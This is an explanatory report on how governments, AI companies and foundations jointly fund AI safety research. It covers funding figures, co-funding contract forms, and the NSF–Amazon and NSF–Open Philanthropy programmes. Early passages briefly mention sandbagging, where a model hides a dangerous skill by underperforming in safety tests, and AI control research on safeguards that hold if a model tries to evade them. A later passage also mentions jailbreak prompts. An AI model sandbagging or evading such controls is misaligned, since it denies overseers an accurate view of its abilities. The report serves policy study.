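# Public-private co-funding of AI safety research through national science agencies and international bodies

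## What co-funding is and why governments and AI companies do it

Co-funding means that at least one public funder and at least one private funder pay for the same research programme. In AI safety, the public funder is usually a science agency or a government institute, and the private funder is an AI company or a charitable foundation. Britain's Alignment Project is a recent example. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body within the British science ministry, leads it, and its backers include OpenAI and Microsoft. According to a February 2026 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund had reached over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the first grants were going to 60 projects in eight countries.

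### What the money pays for

AI safety research is the study of how to find, prevent and contain serious harm from AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It divides the field into four areas: assessing risks, building systems that behave as specified, controlling systems after deployment, and preparing society for the failures that still occur.

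AI safety research includes uplift studies, which measure how much more a would-be attacker could do with a model's help, for instance towards making a biological weapon. Work on sandbagging looks for ways to detect when a model performs below its true ability during a safety test, which could hide a dangerous skill until after release. Research on AI control develops safeguards meant to hold even if the model tries to get round them.

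AI control shows how companies and governments can both use research that foundations funded. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, developed the approach with grants from several philanthropic funders. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind and staff at UK AISI have since endorsed it.

### Who pays, and how much

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, employ their own safety researchers. Foundations and wealthy donors fund non-profits and academics. Science agencies such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which covers most fields, make grants to universities. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test and study advanced models, sometimes also fund outside research.

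Only the philanthropic part has anything like a running tally. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers eleven funders. These are the six with the largest expected or recent giving:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
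| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |

The eleven rows total roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The bulletin's author calls many of the numbers best guesses and warns that some money is counted twice, because one funder on the list may give to another. The 2026 figures are much less certain than the 2025 ones. Longview's figure doubles about six months of growth in the total on its website. The OpenAI Foundation's is estimated from $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. More than half of the 2026 total is money that a single donor, Coefficient Giving, is expected to give.

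The totals also depend on how funding is classified. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns each of the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2025 to one or two causes, based on its website. It puts 86% of the money under AI, whereas the bulletin counts the whole round.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) provides a rough check. It estimated that philanthropy for climate mitigation was $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times the figure for AI safety in 2024, which implies $450–750 million for AI safety. Coefficient Giving wrote the piece to recruit donors and had a strong incentive to stress how small the field is, but its range is compatible with the bulletin's. An estimate of about half a billion dollars of AI safety philanthropy in 2025 therefore seems defensible, though with a wide margin of error. For comparison, *An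 overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017.

Spending inside companies is much harder to determine. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. Some labs publish partial figures. Anthropic devotes between 6% and 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* (September 2026). But this figure covers monitoring of systems already in use and does not show how much the company spends on safety research.

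Governments announce their spending separately, and many announcements combine cash with non-cash support. Radar Digital's *UK announces £600 million for AI and biosecurity* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Britain announced a biosecurity laboratory with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in technology credits. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) attributes the £200 million to OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Adding such sums to the philanthropic total would give a number with no clear meaning.

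### The case for public money

The standard economic argument is that the results of safety research benefit people who did not pay for them, so a firm that counts only its own returns will do too little. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works this out in a model of an AI supply chain. One company sells access to a language model, and at least two competing firms build products on it. The events run in this order:

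1. The model company decides how much safety training to pay for.
2. It bargains with each firm over the access fee.
3. Each firm adds whatever further safety training it wants.
4. The firms choose how much to produce and compete for customers.

A firm's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*N*^*β*, where *N* is the effective amount of safety data behind its version of the model, *b* is the size of the penalty for imperfect safety training, and *β* is how quickly that penalty shrinks with more data. The model company pays for all of its own safety training but recovers only what it can collect in fees. Suppose an improvement costs 6 and is worth 10 to the firms, and bargaining gives the model company half of that value. The company would lose 1 by making the improvement, so it doesn't, even though the company and the firms together would gain 4.

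Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as toxic text or unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. In the basic version, accidents hurt the product firms through lost reputation or penalties, but many real harms fall on outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, which harms the people depicted, and adds that incentives to prevent harm weaken further when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

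Companies still have some incentive to invest in safety themselves. In Tsoy's model, competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges that a developer can lose its users' trust by releasing a risky model. The economic argument for public funding is strongest for exploratory research, which has large upfront costs and results that rivals can copy. It is much weaker for work that improves a company's own product, such as making its chatbot more polite. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that exploratory research is probably in short supply and that public grants "remain essential", but concedes that nobody knows what mix of exploratory and incremental research AI safety will need.

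O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 specialists which research areas were important and which would advance measurably with an extra $10 million over two years. The specialists rated eight areas as important but unlikely to advance measurably with that funding, including protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and understanding how models reason internally. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments are better placed to make investments of the size and length these areas need. The sample is small, and some areas had only three or four ratings, so the ranking is weak evidence at most.

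Companies may also neglect research that could make their products look bad. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer can have an incentive to understate what its model can do in order to meet regulatory standards, and so to underinvest in finding hidden capabilities. They add that some companies, including Anthropic, do some of this work anyway. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) want universities to take up "inconvenient questions" that a profit-seeking laboratory tends to pass over. But they also write that recent experience in the United States has shown that governments can use research funding to enforce ideological compliance.

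The main worry about public money in a joint programme is that taxpayers may subsidise work the companies would have done anyway.

### The case for private money

Companies can contribute computing power and access to their models, which are harder to replace than cash. Chesterman and Loy note that industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that in 2021 Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US federal government allocated to all non-defence academic research on AI. A university group that wants to study the most capable systems needs someone else's computers and, usually, someone else's model. One respondent to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues thought support would do the most good if it let independent researchers work with cutting-edge models.

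Companies also know things about their systems that outsiders don't. According to Casper and colleagues, frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety evaluations. Researchers with no contact with a developer would struggle to learn how this oversight works, let alone where it fails.

Companies have both scientific and commercial reasons to co-fund safety research. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, gave a scientific reason for backing the Alignment Project. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* quotes her: "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Casper and colleagues add that doubts about the reliability of AI agents hold back their adoption, so research that settles those doubts helps to sell the product. They also describe safety research as an area of mutual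 interest, where competitors can share much of what they learn with little disadvantage to themselves, at least outside sensitive intellectual property.

These motives are respectable, but they are also the source of the main worry about company involvement, which is capture of the research agenda, meaning the questions a field works on and the share of effort each gets. If companies supply the machines, the models and part of the money, researchers may shift towards the problems that companies want solved. Some studies try to measure whether this happens.

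### The forms that co-funding takes

The word covers several quite different contracts.

- Pooled fund: contributions go into one account, and the fund awards them under one set of terms. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund works this way for philanthropic donors; a public agency paying into such an account alongside them would make it co-funding.
- Parallel awards: the funders share one selection process, after which each pays its own share under its own contract. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four Canadian projects that belong to the Alignment Project but draw their money from Canada's own research programme.
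- Aligned pledges: each funder keeps control of its own spending and promises to direct it at a shared agenda. A ministry and a foundation might each undertake to spend a tenth of their AI budgets on the Singapore priorities.
- In-kind contribution: a partner gives computing time, model access, data or staff time instead of cash. Nvidia, the chipmaker, has promised British researchers computing worth $50 million a year for five years, as reported in The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*.
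- Matched funding: public money becomes available only if a private partner contributes a set share. An agency might offer £1 million to any university that finds a company willing to add another £1 million.

A single programme can combine several of these. Its headline total can overstate what the funders spend, because a computing credit counted at list price may cost the giver far less than the same sum in cash.

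### Five points of influence

A funder can shape the research at five stages, and the form of the contract does not determine who does so. In a hypothetical programme, a science agency and a company that sells a chatbot jointly fund research on whether chatbots deceive their users.

1. Writing the call. The call is the document that invites proposals and lists the eligible topics. If the company helps to draft it, the list might omit tests on products already on sale. This influence is hard to detect afterwards, because the missing proposals never existed.
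2. Selecting projects. With a seat on the review panel, the company can mark down a proposal that threatens it, or simply read what its critics are planning.
3. Setting award terms. The grant contract decides who owns the code and any patents, and what researchers may do with their access to the company's model.
4. Controlling results. A right to read papers before publication may serve only to protect trade secrets. A right to delay or veto them is another matter.
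5. Renewing or ending the money. This needs no clause at all, since a researcher who hopes for a second grant has a reason to be tactful in the first.

The usual protection is a firewall, a written rule that keeps a funder out of a particular decision. Funders most naturally use one for project selection, where favouritism would look worst. That firewall doesn't cover the other four stages, so a programme can truthfully claim that its corporate partner had no say in which projects were chosen, even if that partner wrote the topics and can end its funding next year.

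### Additionality and crowding out

Additionality is the research that would not have happened without the funding. Suppose a company would have spent $10 million on safety research in its own laboratory this year. It gives $10 million to a joint fund and cuts its laboratory's budget by $6 million. Its total spending rises from $10 million to $14 million, so only $4 million of its contribution is additional.

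If the government also puts 10 into the same fund, the announced total is 20. The field gains 14 if the government's share is new money, but only 4 if the government took it from another safety programme.

Economists call it crowding out when public money replaces private spending, as it does here if the government's offer prompted the company's cut. In Tsoy's formula, the model company's safety data and a product firm's own data both contribute to the same quantity *N*, and each further unit of *N* is worth less than the last. If a public grant pays for safety data that every firm can use, a firm that was content with its old level of *N* can reach it while buying less data of its own. This suggests that crowding out is most likely for research that closely resembles what companies already do, which is also the research they are likely to be keenest to co-fund.

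Co-funding can also lead a company to spend more on its own research, which economists call crowding in. If the joint programme finds a promising method, the company might keep spending 10 on its own laboratory and add 2 to develop the method. If both contributions of 10 to the joint fund are new money, the fund of 20 then increases total spending in the field by 22.

In practice, nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows what it would have spent otherwise. Total spending is also an incomplete measure. The 6 that the company moved out of its own laboratory in the first example added nothing to the total, but it may have replaced private work with published research by people the company does not employ. The value of that change depends on the terms of the award.

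## The National Science Foundation and Amazon: Fairness in AI, 2019 to 2022

In March 2019 NSF and Amazon announced a joint grant programme for research on fairness in AI. Natarajan (2019), a vice-president in Amazon's Alexa voice assistant group, wrote in *Amazon and NSF collaborate to accelerate fairness in AI research* that each partner would commit up to $10 million over three years.

Fairness research studies whether AI systems serve some groups of people worse than others, and how to correct this. A typical example is a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with some regional accents. The field only partly overlaps with AI safety, but the programme is a useful early case of a federal agency and a company jointly funding research on a technology the company sells.

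Amazon was also in a dispute with researchers in this field. Government Technology's *Amazon’s Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*, a reprint of a 2019 Seattle Times article, describes a study by Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini of Rekognition, Amazon's facial-recognition product. They found Rekognition worse than rival products from IBM and Microsoft at identifying the gender of female and darker-skinned faces. Amazon objected to their method and said they had not tested a more recent version. Such research could help Amazon improve its products but also embarrass the company.

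### Three rounds of grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF) selected 34 projects: 10 in 2020, 11 in 2021 and 13 in 2022. In the first call for proposals, *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* (2019), NSF expected to spend $7.6 million on six to nine projects of $750,000 to $1.25 million each, lasting up to three years. Amazon was to provide half of that money, according to Government Technology. By the last call, in 2021, NSF had lowered the range to between $600,000 and $1 million per project and expected to make 10 to 12 awards.

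The first ten projects involved 35 researchers, according to Amazon Science's *National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon, awards 11 Fairness in AI grant projects*. Some worked on theory, such as using game theory to understand fairness. Others applied AI to social problems, such as racial disparities in health care and the fair distribution of food. The National Science Foundation's *NSF and Amazon collaborate to advance fairness in AI* (2021) describes the second group of projects, which included one that used crowdsourcing to find bias in AI systems and another that aimed to make legal documents understandable to the public.

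Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon, announces latest Fairness in AI* describes the 2022 projects in more detail. A University of Illinois team set out to make speech recognition work equally well for people with regional accents, second-language accents and disabilities. The project had three parts:

1. Black-box tests, which measure how well a recogniser works for each group without looking inside it.
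2. Glass-box tests, which identify the particular speech sounds that confuse it.
3. New training methods meant to guarantee equal performance for every group in the available data.

Other teams worked on face recognition, predicting online purchases from users' clicks, and preventing discrimination in advertising auctions and pricing. Several of these subjects are close to Amazon's business. The company may have gained from the research, but outsiders could also use it to better test the company's products. None of the 13 descriptions names a particular company's product as its target, but they are short and general, so this is only weak evidence that researchers avoided criticising the sponsor.

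Public records do not show how much Amazon paid. According to the National Science Foundation's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, the award budgets that NSF publishes include only the agency's own portion. The amounts on Amazon's site probably leave out Amazon's portion too. Amazon Science announced up to $9.5 million for the 2022 round, but the 13 amounts it lists total about $6.3 million, and ten are below $600,000, the minimum the call allowed. If the list covers only NSF's portion, Amazon contributed up to $3.2 million, or about a third of the round. Winners had to acknowledge Amazon's support in their publications, so readers can see that the company was involved.

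### How NSF chose the projects

The rules for the last round are in the National Science Foundation's *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* (2021), a solicitation, which is NSF's term for a call for proposals. The process ran as follows:

1. Applicants sent NSF a proposal with one budget for the whole project, without dividing it between the two funders.
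2. An NSF programme officer reviewed it, usually with three to ten outside experts. They judged its scientific merit, its benefit to society and how well it met the programme's own criteria.
3. The programme officer recommended whether to fund it, and a division director acted on the recommendation.
4. NSF gave Amazon the winners' names, email addresses, institutions and budget requests to NSF.
5. NSF and Amazon told the winners how they would split the cost, and each funder made its own award.

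In the report's terms, these were parallel awards. Amazon could not take part in the review or observe it, and NSF did not show the company the proposals. Amazon received only the number of proposals, the number of organisations that had applied, and the number of proposals in each rating category. This firewall was stricter than the one in NSF's later programme with Open Philanthropy, which gave the funder an observer role.

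This rule mainly benefited applicants who wanted to criticise Amazon or its competitors, because the company could not mark them down or read their rejected proposals.

The 2021 solicitation also allowed people who worked for Amazon or advised it to join a proposal only if their main job was elsewhere, and only in that other capacity. The 2019 version had no such restriction. The later rule still allowed a professor with a part-time Amazon contract to apply, which is reasonable in a field where many academics also work with industry. But it means that a researcher whose role in the project was "independent of Amazon" could still earn income from the company.

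### Working with Amazon after the award

Each winner had an NSF grant and a separate Amazon agreement, which could be a contract or a gift. Each funder managed its award "at its own discretion". This let NSF keep its usual grant rules and Amazon keep control of its money, but the university had to manage two sets of obligations.

Suppose a project costs $900,000, with $500,000 from NSF and $400,000 from Amazon. If Amazon stopped paying, the NSF grant would remain in force, but the team would lose almost half its budget. Whether Amazon could stop halfway through depended on its agreement with the university, and the solicitation does not give the terms of those agreements.

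Amazon's researchers could advise a project only if the winner asked, or if NSF asked and the winner consented. Winners did not have to follow the advice or use any Amazon software. Amazon could also host students as interns, which gave the students industry experience and Amazon a chance to meet possible recruits.

Amazon had more influence through reporting. It could require separate project reports in its own format and ask for phone calls, meetings and site visits. NSF could join the calls and meetings but did not share the project reports it received with Amazon. Amazon could therefore follow the work it was paying for without seeing anything that researchers told NSF in confidence.

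Researchers also had some protection in their dealings with Amazon. NSF would instruct them not to include non-public information in reports to or discussions with the company, so a team that found a flaw in an Amazon product could keep the finding out of its report until publication. Under a looser rule on advice, winners were not to share anything they did not intend to make public, so they could show an Amazon adviser a draft they planned to publish later.

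The solicitation gave Amazon no right to approve or delay a paper. Winners had to publish all results, data and software promptly, though they could choose to hold back data and software that described an invention while they filed a patent application. Of the five points of influence, the programme protected researchers best on control over results and project selection.

### Who could use the code and the inventions

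NSF and Amazon required winners to release all the source code they wrote under a permissive open-source licence, such as BSD or Apache. Such a licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code, even as part of a product whose own source code stays secret.

The funders excluded copyleft licences such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to make its source code available on the same terms. They also excluded the Mozilla Public License, which has a milder version of this requirement.

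Suppose a university team writes a program that detects when hiring software treats men and women differently. Under the Apache licence, Amazon can improve the program, build it into software it sells and keep the improvements secret. Microsoft or a two-person start-up can do the same. Under the GPL, each of them would have to offer its customers the source code.

The permissive rule therefore benefits Amazon and any other firm that wants to use the research in closed products. Public agencies and other academics also benefit because they can use the original code for free. The rule disadvantages people who want later improvements to stay open, including outside auditors who might want to inspect the version a company sells.

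Licensing also gave Amazon some influence over how researchers worked. A team could not build in outside code that would restrict the open-source release of its own software unless it had arranged this with NSF and Amazon beforehand. If the best existing tool carried the GPL, the team had to get an exception or find a substitute. NSF and Amazon could allow exceptions for established open-source projects, but both had to agree, so Amazon could block a technical choice inside a project even though it had no vote on the proposal. This power was narrow, and a legitimate wish to make the results widely usable could explain it.

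Patents came under a different rule. A university could patent an invention, but it had to give both NSF and Amazon a licence to all inventions and written work from the project. The licence was:

- non-exclusive, so the university could also license the invention to others;
- worldwide and royalty-free, so neither funder would ever pay to use it;
- sub-licensable, so Amazon could pass the permission on, for instance to a supplier or a customer.

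Robert Margetta, an NSF spokesman, told the Seattle Times that Amazon would have the same rights as the federal government. The government's free use of inventions is easy to justify because taxpayers helped to finance them. Amazon obtained that right over the whole project while paying only part of the cost. A competitor had no equivalent right and might have had to pay the university to use a patented invention. The university kept the patent and any such income but could not promise a buyer exclusive use, because Amazon already had a licence.

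### What the firewall left open

The firewall covered the choice among proposals, but the two partners had already decided what the proposals should be about. The National Science Foundation's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, written soon after the first awards, traced the programme to a conversation with Amazon more than a year earlier. No public document shows who drafted which part of the call, but Amazon's logo is on its cover and the text describes fair AI as "an important aspect of Amazon's AI initiatives".

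In the call for proposals, the stated goal was trustworthy AI, and projects were expected to "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". The broad list of topics included accountability, harmful effects and mathematical proofs that some definitions of fairness contradict each other. A researcher could have proposed a study of why people are right to reject a particular system, but it would have been a poor fit for the programme's goal.

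The call also required every proposal to include a separate section on how the research would involve testing, pilots or deployment in real systems. NSF returned proposals without this section before review, and reviewers used the section as one of their criteria. The requirement favored research on making a system fairer over research on whether anyone should use the system at all, but it did not tie researchers to corporate products. A Harvard team planned to apply its work to decisions about refugee resettlement, and a team at Bowling Green State University worked inside the juvenile justice system.

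The leader of each project had to have expertise in computer science, and the project had to show computational innovation. Sociologists and lawyers could join, but a purely legal or historical study of Amazon's products would not have qualified. NSF may have wanted these requirements anyway, since its computing directorate ran the programme jointly with its social science directorate. The call does not show which restrictions came from Amazon and which NSF would have imposed without it.

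Amazon also had contact with researchers outside the projects. Grant holders had to budget for two meetings a year, one of them probably in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. Margetta said the Seattle meeting would be at Amazon. The solicitation also advertised the company's own research awards as another source of funding, which gave researchers another reason not to offend Amazon.

### The criticism of 2019

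Researchers disagreed about the programme from the start. Bill Howe of the University of Washington welcomed it as the first funding specifically for fairness in AI. His colleague Nicholas Weber, who studies research funding, complained that corporate sponsors were "piggybacking" on NSF's peer review. Sarah T. Roberts of the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the arrangement to foxes guarding a hen house.

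Weber's best argument was that researchers who refuse company money to avoid a conflict of interest would also lose the chance of a federal grant in their own field. If half of the first $7.6 million was public, $3.8 million of public money was available only to researchers willing to sign an agreement with Amazon. The solicitation offered no option to take NSF's share alone.

In VentureBeat's *Will Amazon's cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research?*, he suggested that Amazon should simply give its money to NSF. That would have removed the company's separate agreements and reports, and therefore the case for a special licence. It is unknown whether Amazon would have given as much on those terms.

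Weber was less persuasive when he warned that Amazon would gain insight into the researchers and institutions that applied. Under the 2019 rules, Amazon received only counts of applicants and the names of the winners, which NSF publishes anyway.

The best-known criticism came from Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, in a May 2019 *Nature* article. Its opening, reproduced in the Dukakis Institute's *The Industry Shaping the Future of AI?*, used the NSF-Amazon programme as the first example of industry trying to shape the science, morality and laws of AI. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), Benkler accepted that companies' input was essential but argued that they must not keep their power "to frame research" on how their systems affect society. He wanted public funding, peer review and openness to civil society, and he wanted governments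 to make companies share data with publicly funded researchers whom the companies could not influence.

The Intercept (2019) later listed the programme among corporate initiatives on AI ethics, alongside Facebook's $7.5 million grant for an ethics centre in Munich.

NSF replied to Benkler in an email, which AIwire published in *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research*. The agency repeated that Amazon had no role in selecting proposals, that Amazon's staff would advise only with the winner's consent, and that the company did not seek information that researchers wanted to keep private. NSF expected the work to produce open-source tools, public datasets and widely accessible papers, and pointed out that many other organisations could benefit.

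This answers the charge that Amazon could favour its friends or take the results for itself, but not Benkler's charge about framing. NSF presented industry's influence on research questions as an advantage, because partnerships bring "use-inspired" problems to universities. Erwin Gianchandani, a senior official in its computing directorate, similarly said in an interview quoted by the CCC Blog that academics benefit from understanding the challenges that industry sees. NSF and Benkler therefore agreed that companies influence what researchers study, but disagreed about whether a company should have that influence over research on its own technology.

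Natarajan had made Amazon's case before Benkler's article appeared, writing that fairness was critical to customers' trust and that the company had to work closely with academics to keep bias out of its systems. He also stressed that NSF would choose the winners independently. In the 2021 and 2022 announcements, he praised the funded projects but did not address the objection about framing.

Benkler had the better argument about data. NSF defended industry partnerships partly by arguing that companies have datasets, computing capacity and knowledge of how people use AI, and that researchers with more of this information would draw better conclusions. But neither solicitation committed Amazon to sharing any datasets. Under the 2019 solicitation, Amazon "may provide" software, including prototypes, and computing infrastructure. Under the 2021 solicitation, it could only refer winners to publicly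 available software and other support. The newer wording reduced the risk that researchers would come to depend on Amazon, but it also meant they received less that they could not have obtained elsewhere.

The practical difficulty with Benkler's position was money. Government Technology reported that NSF had a budget of nearly $8.1 billion in 2019 and faced a proposed cut of more than $1 billion for 2020. Amazon's $10 million over three years was tiny by comparison. NSF could have covered it alone if it had made fairness research a high enough priority, but researchers in a small field could not assume that it would.

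### The end of the programme

The programme made no awards after the 2022 round. This matches the original plan, since Natarajan had announced additional calls only for 2020 and 2021. The National Science Foundation's *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* page, now in the agency's archive, gives no reason for the closure. The simplest explanation is that the three-year commitment ran out, though this does not explain why the partners did not renew it.

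No public evaluation of the programme has been found. After the first awards, NSF said it wanted to learn how to design better partnerships with companies, and it gave Amazon the summary counts partly so that the company could evaluate the programme. The closest substitute is an interview in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*, where Henry Kautz, the NSF division director in charge, said in 2021 that the response to the calls had grown and that the topics had broadened to include language processing, computer vision and criminal justice.

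Growing interest suggests that Amazon's involvement did not drive the field away, but it doesn't show how many researchers stayed away for the reason Weber gave, or whether those who applied chose safer questions. To find out, NSF would have to survey fairness researchers who never applied and compare the co-funded projects with fairness research it funded alone.

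## The National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, another programme with private funding, this time from philanthropists who did not sell AI products. Its partners were Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Good Ventures funds most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. A learning-enabled system is any system that uses machine learning, so the programme was open to research on self-driving cars, medical software and chatbots.

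In the solicitation, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the agency planned to spend $20 million over two years on about nine projects a year. It offered two sizes of grant:

- Foundation projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, with at most five awards per round.
- Synergy projects could receive between $800,001 and $1.5 million over four years, with at most four awards per round.

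Nine projects at the maximum size would have cost $10 million. In the first round, NSF slightly exceeded its plan, awarding $10.9 million to 11 projects.

NSF does not appear to have issued a similar announcement for the second round, which had a deadline in January 2024. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems, lists two of the awards. A Purdue University team is working on ways to find and repair faults in autonomous vehicle software. A Georgia Tech team is combining learning methods that use a model of the physical system with methods that don't. Both grants run from October 2024 to September 2027.

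### How much of the money was private

The solicitation gives a planned total of $20 million but doesn't divide it among the partners. Open Philanthropy lists a $5 million grant to NSF, which was to pass the money on to researchers through the programme. Assuming this was the only private contribution, private money made up a quarter of the programme if the $20 million included the grant, and a fifth if it didn't.

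A quarter is the more natural reading, because NSF described $20 million as the total it would invest. Good Ventures may have contributed separately, but this is unlikely because it usually pays for Open Philanthropy's grants.

On that reading, each private dollar came with three public ones. This would have been attractive to Open Philanthropy, whose own budget for this kind of work was small. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, a much narrower category than its total giving on AI safety. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) At $10 million a year, the NSF programme was nearly as large.

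However, the partnership's value depended on the research it funded. If NSF would have spent the same $15 million on safe robots anyway, Open Philanthropy's money added $5 million of research and a new label for NSF's share. No public document shows what NSF would have done without the partnership.

### One fund under NSF's rules

This was a pooled fund, and the money and the information moved as follows:

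1. Open Philanthropy gave its contribution to NSF.
2. Researchers sent their proposals to NSF.
3. NSF ran its usual peer review. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe it and had access to the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews without the reviewers' names.
4. NSF chose the winners and gave each project a grant under its usual conditions.
5. Winners reported to NSF, which shared information from their annual and final reports with both partners.

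The two philanthropic partners therefore saw far more than Amazon, which had no access to proposals or reviews in the fairness programme. But unlike Amazon, they received no separate agreements with winners, no reports of their own and no licence to inventions under the award conditions. Researchers only had to acknowledge the partners' support in publications.

The extra access matters less when the funder has no product to protect. Researchers who wanted to expose flaws in a company's self-driving software, for example, had no reason to fear Open Philanthropy's commercial interests. But Open Philanthropy was also one of the few large private funders in the field, and its staff could read proposals and the reviewers' opinions of them. Applicants who hoped for a later grant from Open Philanthropy therefore had some reason to write with it in mind, even though it had no vote. The access could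 also have helped applicants, since a foundation can offer to fund a good proposal that NSF has turned down.

NSF's conflict-of-interest rule barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in a proposal in any capacity, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. The rule did not cover the two organizations' grantees, so a professor with existing Open Philanthropy funding could apply.

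Pooling also protected the winners if Open Philanthropy changed its mind. Unlike the teams that Amazon co-funded, they received their grants from NSF alone, so Open Philanthropy had no separate payment to withhold. It could still decline to fund another round.

### What the call asked for

NSF and its partners used the call to define a kind of research as well as fund it. Every proposal had to make an end-to-end safety claim, which covers the behaviour of the whole system and not just the part that learns. The claim could rest on mathematics or experiments, but researchers had to state it precisely, list the conditions under which it would hold and explain how they would test it. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked separate sections on these points. Synergy projects also had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

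A team trying to make delivery drones safe might claim that, in winds below 40 kilometres an hour, a drone will come within two metres of a person on at most one flight in 100,000. The learning component would be the neural network that interprets the camera images, the wind limit would be an assumption about the environment, and the validation plan might combine simulation with test flights.

Supporting such a claim takes a lot of testing. If the true rate of dangerous flights is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent flights is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1/100,000, this chance falls to 5% after about 300,000 flights, so a team that wants 95% confidence from testing alone needs about that many flights without a single violation. Simulation can provide them cheaply, but the result then depends on how closely the simulated streets resemble real ones. The call therefore asked for realistic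 but "appropriately pessimistic" test conditions and also welcomed mathematical proof.

The call excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better ordinary performance. A more accurate network for recognising pedestrians would not have qualified, even though it would make the drone safer, whereas a method that lets the drone notice that fog has made its camera unreliable, and land, would have. The exclusion makes sense as a way to fund work that would not otherwise happen, since companies already have a commercial reason to improve accuracy. It must have been hard to apply in borderline cases, because a drone that copes with fog is also a better product.

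NSF also excluded research on protecting systems against adversaries. A project could study drone failures caused by fog but not those caused by a sticker that a vandal had designed to fool the drone. Researchers could still use adversarial methods, in which a program searches for the conditions most likely to cause a failure, as long as the aim was to prepare for accidents. A University of Virginia project used these methods to find rare traffic scenarios that make autonomous vehicles fail.

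The call does not explain the exclusion. NSF had other programmes for security research and may have wanted to avoid overlap. The exclusion limited research on chatbots most, because it ruled out work on jailbreaks, the prompts that users write to get round a model's safeguards.

Some of the call's wording is closer to the concerns of Open Philanthropy, which made its grant under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI. The call warns of systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", a central worry in AI alignment research. It also invites methods for interpreting the internal logic of trained models and covers "foundational" systems that developers later adapt to many uses. The partners' logos are on the cover and the text refers to their joint goals, but no public document shows who proposed which sentence.

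### Which projects won

NSF's short summaries of the 11 first-round projects, together with the abstracts of the two second-round awards, show where the money went.

| Main subject | First round | Second-round awards identified |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, robots, power systems and other autonomous machines | 6 | 2 |
| General methods for machine learning | 3 | 0 |
| Generative AI | 2 | 0 |

The boundaries between rows are a matter of judgement. For example, one of the three projects on general methods, at the University of Pennsylvania, included robotics specialists and could go in the first row.

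The largest group studied machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton team worked on a supervisor that watches a robot or self-driving car and intervenes when necessary. Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, studied how electricity systems that use machine learning behave in rare events. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta University wanted to assess the safety of autonomous systems in two ways. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes these as a yes-or-no verdict and a numerical measure.

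Some projects worked on general methods. One at the University of Wisconsin-Madison aimed to detect inputs unlike anything in a system's training data. A three-university team led from Michigan worked on distributional reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its average reward, but a high average can still include a rare disaster. The distributional version estimates the whole range of possible rewards, so the system can avoid actions with a small chance of a very bad outcome.

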